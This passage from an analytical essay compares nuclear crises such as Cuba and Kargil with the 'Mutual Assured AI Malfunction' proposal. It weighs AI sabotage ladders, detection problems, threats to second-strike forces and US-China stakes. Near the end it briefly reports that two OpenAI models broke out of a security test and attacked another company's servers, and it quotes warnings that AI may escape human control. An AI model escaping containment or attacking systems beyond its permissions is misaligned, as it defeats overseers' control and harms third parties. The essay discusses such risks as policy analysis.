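Downes and Glaser set aside most of these cases and looked only for demands that a government had backed with an explicit or implied nuclear threat. They found ten since 1945, three of which plausibly succeeded: the American threat to keep bombing Japan after Hiroshima, the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

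In two of the ten cases, stakes alone explain little about the outcome. Japan had everything at stake in 1945 but surrendered because it could not retaliate. North Vietnam cared far more than the United States about the outcome of their war, and in 1969 it ignored Nixon's threat. But that case is a poor test of anyone's resolve, because Nixon's secret nuclear alert, meant to frighten the Soviets into putting pressure on Hanoi, was so muddled that they could not tell what it was for.

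China made a limited concession to the Soviet Union in 1969. After the two countries clashed over a border island that March, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities, and Beijing returned to border talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept this as a success for nuclear coercion but call it "feeble." China agreed only to negotiate, and it kept its soldiers on the island.

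Downes and Glaser argue that in most nuclear crises, nobody could have predicted the winner from the two sides' weapons and interests. Governments consider both when they decide whether to enter a crisis or stay in it, and those that are clearly outmatched drop out. Those that remain tend to be evenly matched in commitment and capability combined, so the result depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. The exception is a threat the target did not foresee. Japan did not know about the atomic bomb when it chose to fight on, so it had not already taken the bomb into account.

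If this is right, the side with more at stake may have no general tendency to win, even though stakes matter a great deal. Similarly, height helps in basketball but is a poor guide to who scores most among professionals, because short players must be exceptionally skilled to become professionals.

### Two crises compared

The studies classify three of the crises as follows.

| | Cuba, 1962 | Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Kargil, 1999 |
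|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | American victory | American victory | Indian victory, with India superior |
| Higgins and colleagues | No change | Draw | No clear superiority on either side |
| Downes and Glaser | Successful American compellence, with some Soviet gains | Excluded as Chinese deterrence | Excluded as Pakistani deterrence |

#### Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded their removal and sent the navy to stop further deliveries. American forces moved to their second-highest level of alert. Within a week, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

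During the Cuban missile crisis, the American nuclear arsenal was about eight times the size of the Soviet one, so people who think superiority wins often cite the case. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev must be more afraid of American weapons than they were of his. But Kennedy remarked early in the crisis that the missiles in Cuba made little difference, because the Soviets could already blow up the United States. Twenty years later, six of his former advisers wrote in *Time* that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered and how much strong conventional forces nearby had helped.

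The Cuban missile crisis also fits the view that stakes decide crises, since Cuba is about 90 miles from Florida and several thousand from Moscow. But the United States had more nuclear weapons and a much stronger navy in the Caribbean as well as more at stake. Any of these advantages would lead us to expect an American success, so we can't use the outcome to tell which explanation is right.

Berlin is slightly more informative. Soviet troops surrounded the city, it was far closer to Moscow than to Washington, and the Soviet Union had an ally to save there. If distance and local strength had decided the outcome, Khrushchev should have forced the Western powers out in 1958 or 1961, but he failed both times. This supports nuclear superiority as the explanation, since the United States had it in both places. But in both places Washington was also defending an existing arrangement against a Soviet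 attempt to change it, which may have given it the stronger will.

Arsenals and stakes don't fully explain even the Cuban crisis. Preble and Ruiz complain that theories built on them treat unique events as interchangeable, and point out that one person's judgment kept one crisis from going nuclear. They are probably thinking of a Soviet submarine near Cuba that American ships were trying to force to the surface. By some accounts, one officer aboard talked the captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. If he had failed, nobody would now cite the crisis as evidence that superiority or resolve brings victory.

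#### Kargil

In the spring of 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Indian troops discovered that Pakistani soldiers had occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. The posts, near the town of Kargil, overlooked a road that supplied Indian forces farther north. India fought uphill to retake them and lost more than 500 soldiers. In early July, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed under pressure from Clinton to withdraw.

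Kroenig counts this as a win for the superior nuclear power, but it is not clear that India was one. Higgins and colleagues cite estimates for those years that range from effectively zero to 90 weapons for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan. American intelligence after the 1998 tests suggested that Pakistan had turned most of its nuclear material into weapons while India had not. Neither government is likely to have based its decisions on a nuclear lead, since outside experts could not find one.

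The stakes were no easier to rank. Pakistan's leaders believed that Kashmir, a Muslim-majority territory, should have been theirs since independence in 1947. India was losing ground it already held, along with a road its army needed. Both countries bordered the battlefield, so a measure based on distance can't show which had more at stake.

Conventional strength and diplomacy explain the outcome better. India had the larger army and air force, and it won the support of most foreign governments, including the United States, Pakistan's old partner. It won that support partly by ordering its pilots not to cross the line. India therefore could not cut the supply routes on Pakistan's side, and its infantry had to attack the posts from below. *Threading the Needle* describes this trade-off between containing a war and winning it.

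Pakistan's nuclear weapons probably helped keep the fighting on India's side of the line, which is why Downes and Glaser classify the case as deterrence. But the weapons did not enable Pakistan to keep the territory it had seized. Its generals seem to have expected India to accept the loss rather than risk a larger war between two nuclear powers. India fought in a way that kept that risk low, and it had enough soldiers to succeed.

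## What could a state behind in AI threaten its rival with?

In a contest of resolve, the weaker side needs some way to make disaster more likely. China had one in 1996, because no American president could be sure of destroying all its missiles before one hit an American city. Being behind in AI does not itself give a state such a weapon, so the state has to threaten something it can still damage, whether that is the rival's AI project or something else the rival values.

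### The MAIM proposal

The best-known proposal is to threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will make this threat against any rival that tries to build superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

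A state that is behind in AI would threaten its rival out of fear that the rival will gain a monopoly on superintelligence. A state with that monopoly might quickly design weapons that nobody else could match, an advantage Hendrycks and colleagues compare to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. If it lost control of the AI, other states would still be in danger. The state that is behind therefore has reason to act whether it expects its rival's project to succeed or to go wrong.

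A small lead in AI could become a monopoly through an "intelligence recursion." *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to their critics, defines this as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. If thousands of AI systems were designing their own successors at machine speed, a country a few months ahead might leave everyone else far behind.

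The weaker state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and then covertly sabotaging the rival's training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks, then strike data centers and power plants with missiles. The most severe step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep this from turning into a war. Governments would explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that neither mistakes a small attack for the start of a large one. They would build data centers far from cities, where a strike would kill few people. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs a chatbot. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals lost hope of stopping them. This last idea has a precedent in the 1972 treaty by which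 Washington and Moscow limited their missile defenses and left themselves open to attack.

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state attacks before its rival's project is finished, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace between the superpowers depended on neither gaining anything by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they meant the comparison loosely, and that their case rests on how exposed AI projects are.

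### Stopping a project or punishing a country

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that what it wants to do will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will be worse off even if it succeeds. A state behind in AI could threaten to wreck its rival's training run, which is denial, or to black out a city in retaliation for the run, which is punishment.

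If a threat of denial puts only the AI project itself at risk, the threatened government might as well keep going and hope the project survives. Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and another RAND colleague pointed out that a government that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to the leading state and that finishing the project will cost another 10. If sabotage destroys the project with probability q, carrying on is worth

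100(1 − q) − 10

on average, while stopping is worth nothing. The leader stops only if q is above 90 percent. If sabotage has an even chance of working, carrying on is still worth 40, and the weaker state has to add a threat whose expected cost is more than that. If the leader thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that its rival would carry out the threat, the harm has to exceed 400.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, so it has no objection in principle to threatening data centers. But it expects that sabotage would only delay a determined state. A government that wanted to stop its rival would then have to make broader threats, which are more likely to start a war.

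The same distinction applies to the choices China had in 1996.

| Threat by the state that is behind in AI | Type | Nearest equivalent for China in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of training runs | Denial | Disabling the carriers, which China could not do |
| Missile strikes on data centers | Mainly denial, with some punishment | Sinking the carriers, which it could not do either |
| Attacks on power grids or other civilian targets, without nuclear weapons | Punishment | Nothing that could reach the United States |
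| Nuclear attack on a city | Punishment | The Los Angeles remark, as Tyler reported it |

Only the last row closely resembles the remark about Los Angeles. China's long-range missiles could have punished the United States for intervening, but they could not have driven off the carriers or carried an army across the strait. Most of the MAIM ladder is more like what China did after the crisis, when it bought destroyers and missiles that might keep the US Navy away.

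A state behind in AI can make the threat in the last row only if it has nuclear weapons, and it could make the same threat if AI did not exist. The political scientist James Fearon takes roughly this view in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Like Powell, Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, and he thinks the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of conventional power. He gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China or South Korea, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon thinks a nuclear state could answer coercion by an AI-rich rival in the same way, as long as it cared enough about the issue.

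North Korea uses its nuclear weapons to deter invasion, which is less ambitious than using them to stop a foreign AI project. If the project is already running, the demand to stop is compellence, because the leading state has to abandon the project in full view of its own public. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states seldom succeed at compellence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is better suited to preventing an intelligence recursion (AI autonomously developing better AI) before anyone starts one.

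Threatening a city over a data center would also go further than the Chinese officer did in Freeman's later account, because it would be a threat to use nuclear weapons first. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. Other governments might accept that argument for a cyberattack, but a nuclear first strike would still be suicidal, which was Blair's objection to General Zhu's threat.

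The leader can also make nuclear threats. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that the American and Chinese arsenals probably discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. He is just as sure that smaller or more ambiguous attacks would fall below the threshold for a nuclear response, and that nobody knows in advance where that threshold is.

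A conventional missile strike might be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, observes that China apparently cannot strike the United States with long-range missiles that the Americans would know were non-nuclear. A missile headed for a data center would look like the start of a nuclear war until it landed. Delaney sees this as a reason for China to hold back. In Schelling's terms it is also a source of pressure, because China could raise the risk of nuclear war without choosing to start one. Of the steps aimed at AI itself, such a strike comes closest to brinkmanship, and its danger comes from the possibility that the warhead is nuclear.

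### Where would a government draw the line?

AI development has no event as clearly recognizable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which the leader advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion can serve as a threshold, but that "AGI" would be too vague. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja say, the leading state will learn from the first small acts of sabotage that it has gone too far.

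The power grid's survival is weak evidence of deterrence, because it may still be running only because no government had good reason to attack it. Taiwan may likewise have escaped invasion in 1996 because China was not planning one. The crisis also shows the danger of an unclear line, which deters a government that assumes the worst but which a government that wants to press on can easily read as permission. Beijing took Washington's silence about the November exercises as a sign that it could safely go further.

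Sabotage also works poorly as a message if the target cannot tell who did it. Critics complained that a state might not know who had attacked its AI project, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of losing the project deters no matter who is responsible. That is a good answer if the purpose is denial. But when a training run fails for no apparent reason, the leading state cannot learn from the failure that Beijing or Moscow has reached its limit, and its engineers may simply look for a bug.

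MIRI objects that the recursion line comes too late. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so a company could get most of the way to a recursion through ordinary product development. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Governments could watch these more easily, but the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for earlier lines if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, though they have not said where those lines should be.

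### Could anyone see it coming?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies would probably watch the wrong things. Chips and data centers are fairly easy to count, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are harder to track. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. The Chinese company built it for much less than comparable American models had cost, and senior US officials said it surprised them.

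A government could miss a rival's real bid for dominance or mistake a commercial project for one. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival makes a real bid in one year out of 20, and that an intelligence agency detects 90 percent of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Only about a third of its alarms would be real (0.045/0.14). The same problem arises in detecting any rare event, so an agency would have to be extremely accurate before its alarms justified bombing another country.

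Arnold adds that the spying could itself make matters worse. An agent who can find out how far a laboratory has gotten can often steal its work too, so the laboratory cannot tell whether a spy is monitoring its progress to keep the peace or stealing its work to get ahead. Each side would also have good reason to spread false reports that it was behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept nearly all of this but say it is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments would be guessing about each other's progress even without MAIM, and that inspections would at least reduce the guesswork. The proposal did not create the uncertainty, but a government that has publicly promised to attack would lose face by ignoring an alarm, which makes false alarms more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja also assume that states would otherwise attack without any rules. Mazarr sees little sign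 of that so far, since the Americans believe they are ahead and Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition.

It is also unclear how the weaker state would obtain inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues say it could demand them under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because the state would need inspections to identify the projects it is threatening to sabotage. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but it would then be relying on punishment again.

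### Would sabotage work?

A company training a model saves its progress regularly, so engineers who discover sabotage can go back to an earlier copy. MIRI also points to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It is probably the most famous sabotage program, yet it likely affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many companies and locations, and an operator who noticed an attack could turn off the power. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had watched, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

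Mazarr thinks larger attacks are no more promising. He counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and says neither government could hit them all without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a state whose sabotage had failed would need nuclear weapons even for denial. Delaney lists one nuclear option, exploding a few warheads high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the continent. He thinks this could set AI back by years. It would also cut off electricity to much of the population, so Washington would be very unlikely to treat it as a limited attack on computers.

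Hendrycks and Khoja find AI projects much more fragile. The most advanced work requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security. A powerful state could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could protect itself against these threats, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

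They also say that sabotage could be useful even without stopping the project, because it could push the leader toward safer methods or force it to spend on protection. A leader that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions.

The delay a weaker state would need to cause depends on how far behind it is. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If that were still the gap when it mattered, setting the United States back six months would erase it, unless the United States did the same to China. The same setback would do little for a country five years behind, so sabotage helps a close competitor most. Theft might help such a competitor even more. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, though it would still have fewer chips to run it on.

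To estimate how likely all this is to matter, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack American AI effectively enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgments, and adding ten points to each would raise the result to 39 percent.

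Some analysts would rather make sabotage harder. Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States to hide, spread out and defend its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks. Such resilience is nearly the opposite of the MAIM advice to stay vulnerable. If it worked, the weaker state would lose its means of denial and have little to threaten its rival with except nuclear weapons.

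### What if the leader finishes first?

Mazarr and his colleagues also point out that a leading state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack, so the threat would give that state a reason to hurry. MIRI thinks recursive self-improvement could plausibly happen too fast for anyone to notice and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt." That may be true of sabotage that is already prepared. It is less convincing for the escalation ladder as a whole, because the weaker state has to take time to detect the recursion, try something small, wait to see whether its rival stops, and then persuade its own leaders to do something more dangerous. A recursion that took three months would probably be over before the weaker state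 reached the top of the ladder.

The time limit is an important difference from the Taiwan crisis. China could suspend its pressure in October 1995 and resume it in November, and its missiles would be just as threatening the next year. A state that expects to lose its leverage has much less reason to wait, and its position is more like Japan's in 1941. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

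### Could an AI lead take the threat away?

So far the weaker state has always been able to fall back on its nuclear weapons. A large enough lead in AI might take away that option too. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which survive by hiding, and could greatly improve missile defense. Either would reduce the harm the leader expected from a war and so raise the risk it was willing to run. They nevertheless say MAIM would exist alongside mutual assured destruction rather than replace it.

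By this argument, if AI cannot threaten the weaker state's nuclear forces, that state has less to fear from a rival's AI monopoly and less reason to risk a war over it. If AI can threaten those forces, the state has strong reason to act, but its most powerful threat will soon lose its force.

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could protect the leading state from nuclear retaliation. That state would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to hit submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together beforehand. The defender could make this harder with decoys.

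Suppose the defender has 100 separate weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). If AI raised the chance for each weapon to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all would rise to about 90 percent. That would still leave a one-in-ten chance that at least one weapon survived, which is within the range of 5 to 15 percent calculated earlier for China's silos in 1996. Even a tenfold cut in each weapon's chance of survival might therefore leave the weaker state in about the position China was in when the officer made his remark.

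This calculation assumes that each weapon must be disabled separately, but a cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders might disable them all at once, and AI could be especially good at finding a way in. Fearon answers that governments can disconnect the most important systems from outside networks and use printed code tables as well as encryption. He also expects any failure to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the orders got through.

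Fearon is even more skeptical of a perfect defense. Missiles can change course in flight, and a country facing a good shield could deliver its weapons some other way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defense. He also suggests that a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

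Several others share his conclusion. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss some of it, potentially leaving dozens of warheads. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that AI could not give a state total dominance while other states kept a secure second-strike force. Mazarr doubts that superweapons able to disarm a rival will appear suddenly, because he expects AI to advance unevenly and in many small steps.

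However, Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead in AI might make a disarming first strike possible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would give a state time to protect its forces, but that without AI comparable to its rival's, it could not keep up and would eventually lose its deterrent.

The disagreement is largely about speed. Most of Fearon's countermeasures would work if a country had years to build and test them, but they are much less reassuring if the leader's AI could find a new weakness every month. Fearon acknowledges that delays could matter, at least for conventional forces. No one has put a well-founded probability on a disarming strike, because it depends on machines that do not exist yet. Still, the skeptics have the easier case to make, since the weaker state needs only a few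 of its weapons to survive and the leader has to find nearly all of them.

Even a partial advantage could be dangerous, as Powell found with imperfect missile defenses. Mueller stresses that stability also depends on what leaders think AI can do, so a government might attack because it wrongly believed its submarines were about to become detectable.

Some of the remedies would add to the danger. Fearon mentions missiles that receive their targets before launch and need no further contact, which would prevent a hostile AI from taking them over but also prevent their owner from calling them back. Bombs hidden in another country would be hard to guard, and losing one would be disastrous. A state that relied on such weapons might still be able to threaten a stronger rival, but it would have less control over whether the threat was carried out.

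## Would the state behind in AI have more at stake?

A state that is behind in AI could win a contest of resolve if it would lose more from its rival's project succeeding than the rival would lose by stopping. Many writers expect China to be in that position. An American superintelligence could end Communist Party rule, while Washington would give up only part of its lead by slowing down.

### The argument that China would care more

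Wildeford and Delaney set out this argument to criticize it. They start from the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that superintelligence could bring world domination. If so, China should be willing to risk war to avoid American domination, and the United States should prefer giving up some AI development over fighting China. Washington should therefore back down, probably by negotiating a slowdown that binds both countries.

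Delaney writes that Beijing would fear either the party's removal from power or the end of China's status as a great power. Only the first threatens the regime's survival. He notes that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as challenging its core interests.

American AI executives have given Beijing some reason to worry. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI, and hoped for an "eternal 1991." The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and its Communist Party lost power, so a Chinese official could easily read the phrase as a plan to bring about the same in China.

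Washington could promise to leave the party alone, but Delaney doubts that this would help much, because nobody could enforce the promise once the United States had an overwhelming advantage. As one remedy, he considers building the promise into American AI models, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create successors without the same rule. He thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. Beijing had a milder version of this problem in 1995, when it wanted a communiqué because Clinton's private letter would not bind the next president.

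Delaney thinks most American voters care little about dominating the world and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. If both countries remained powerful, the United States would still get most of what it wants, so it would have good reason to negotiate.

### Unequal stakes in numbers

Powell's formula for critical risk is (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the gain from winning, s is the loss from submitting, and d is the loss from war. If winning would only preserve each government's present position, w is zero and critical risk is s/d.

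| Unequal stakes | Loss from submitting (s) | Loss from war (d) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| United States | 15 | 100 | 15% |

If the risk of war rises steadily, the United States yields when it reaches 15 percent, long before China would. If war did China twice as much damage, China's limit would be 30 percent, so it would still outlast the United States.

However, Beijing's expected loss is 60 only if it is sure what an American superintelligence would do to it. If it saw only a one-in-four chance of that outcome, its expected loss would be 15 and its limit would match the American one.

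Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either government would be sure enough to act. A state would have to recognize that its rival was about to dominate it, which is hard when nobody knows how quickly superintelligence would turn into military power. It would also have to treat a training run as something like an act of war, although governments now regard training as normal business and bombing a data center as outrageous. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China might find out too late to make a threat.

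China's loss also depends on whether its nuclear deterrent would survive. If it did, the limits on dominance that Lalwani and Winter-Levy described in the 80,000 Hours interview would still apply. The party might then lose influence abroad but keep power at home, and 60 would be far too high an estimate of its loss. Destroying nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons looks very difficult even with advanced AI, so this is a serious weakness in the argument that China would care more.

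The American figure may be too low. Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting Chinese terms would mean giving up a chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic, which Washington may not want to do. If the United States expected to gain 25 by winning, its limit would rise from 15 to 32 percent (40/125). American politicians could also attack a settlement as surrender to blackmail, or take the threat for a bluff. Delaney notes that China has followed many "final warnings" with little action.

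His estimates allow a substantial chance of such a mistake. The figures that gave a 25 percent chance of American restraint also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks American AI effectively and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). So even if China cared enough to attack, and did so effectively, the chance of a dangerous confrontation would be two in five.

### What if both sides fear losing everything?

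Some Americans see the race much as Beijing is supposed to. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. According to Katzke and Futerman, the reasoning behind such proposals is that if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, the United States cannot let an adversary get it first. They add that this view had not yet influenced American policy much. According to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since presented a military AI strategy as a way to win the race.

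If each government believes that the loser forfeits its sovereignty, the loss from submitting is 60 for both.

| Equal stakes | Loss from submitting (s) | Loss from war (d) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| United States | 60 | 100 | 60% |

China no longer has more resolve than the United States, so the formula cannot predict who yields. The contest is also much more dangerous, because both sides would hold on past the point where the United States yielded in the first example. A military advantage could now decide the result. If the United States reduced its loss from war to 80, its limit would rise to 75 percent and China would yield first.

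An article published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, describes a still worse situation, the "suicide region," in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. A company would not sell a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but the article argues that a government might build one if the catastrophe would hit everyone, the prize would go only to the winner, and the alternative was certain defeat.

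The catastrophe here is AI escaping human control rather than nuclear war, but the same formula applies. If a government thinks defeat would be at least as bad as the catastrophe, s is at least as large as d and its critical risk is 100 percent, so it would keep going at any level of danger. But this requires defeat to be certain and total. A government that expected to keep its nuclear deterrent, or to catch up within a few months, would have good reason to stop much earlier.

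Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would be decisive, but they conclude that racing is self-defeating. A race could provoke an attack, and hurried developers would be more likely to lose control of the AI. Even if they kept control, whoever ran the AI would have enough power to endanger American democracy. Winning would therefore be worth much less than supporters of a race suppose.

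They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, the two governments need a way to check on each other more than they need to know which of them cares more. The American loss of 15 in the first example is also reasonable only if China slows down, because the United States might lose its whole lead by stopping alone.

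### How far behind is China?

How quickly the leading state would lose its lead depends on the size of the gap, which seems small for publicly available models and larger for computing power.

Wildeford and Delaney's six-month estimate dates from 2025, and China seems to have gained ground since. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese essay on AI competition and governance, the model ranked fourth among 189 tested by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou concluded in September that the gap between the two countries was still narrowing. Test scores are only a rough guide to that gap, because companies can tune their models to well-known tests.

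Public rankings also leave out models that American companies have not released. Zhong (2026) recounts in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* how OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, one of them unreleased and more capable than its flagship, had broken out of a security test and attacked another company's servers. China is therefore probably further behind than the rankings suggest.

China also has less computing power than the United States, which Delaney thinks might lead its developers to work on designs that need less. American export controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve this disadvantage. But Zhou reports that many in the industry think electricity now limits the growth of computing power more than chips do, and lists China's energy-rich data center hubs among the places where new capacity is concentrating. If they are right, China's disadvantage may shrink.

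A gap of only a few months makes the stakes more equal. If China were six months behind and the United States stopped for a year while China carried on at the same pace, the United States would lose its lead and end up about six months behind. A small gap also gives Beijing less to fear, because a country that can copy or steal its rival's advances within months may never face a rival with overwhelming power. Delaney counts this among the reasons China might not attack. Katzke and Futerman likewise think an adversary might tolerate a race it believed it could win.

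The difference in computing power is a better reason for Beijing to worry, because in an intelligence recursion the country with more chips could run more AI researchers. Delaney notes that China might be unable to keep up even if it had copies of the same models.

### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese leaders have spoken about AI risk often and fairly bluntly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino," meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. A government safety framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese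 AI goes rogue?*

The starkest warning came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post on the Chinese debate, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

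Qing was worried about what AI might do to humanity, rather than what an American AI might do to the party. A shared danger gives both governments similar stakes. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made this point in the CCTV report. He said that no country wants AI to take over, just as Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid nuclear war.

Qing separately criticized the United States without naming it, complaining of countries that impose round after round of export controls and form exclusive clubs. The essay says these practices widen the gap between rich and poor countries and damage trust. It proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government that thought its rival would soon be able to overthrow it would probably want to start with something more urgent.

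However, the party is unlikely to admit in its own journal that a foreign technology might remove it from power. Christensen's most striking evidence about Taiwan and the regime came from private conversations, and officials may speak differently about AI in private too. The published statements show a fear of losing control of AI, but we can't tell from them whether Chinese leaders also fear for the regime.

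The behavior of Chinese companies gives some reason to doubt that the state behind would have more at stake. According to jacquesthibs, they seem to take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training," which sounds close to the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a red line. Zhipu does not speak for the government, but Beijing would find it awkward to threaten war over an American recursion while a leading Chinese company openly pursued something similar.

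Xi's meetings with President Trump allow a more direct comparison with Taiwan. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, an official Chinese news report (Li and Yan, 2026), says Xi told Trump in Washington on September 24 that the two countries should each develop their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. The governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

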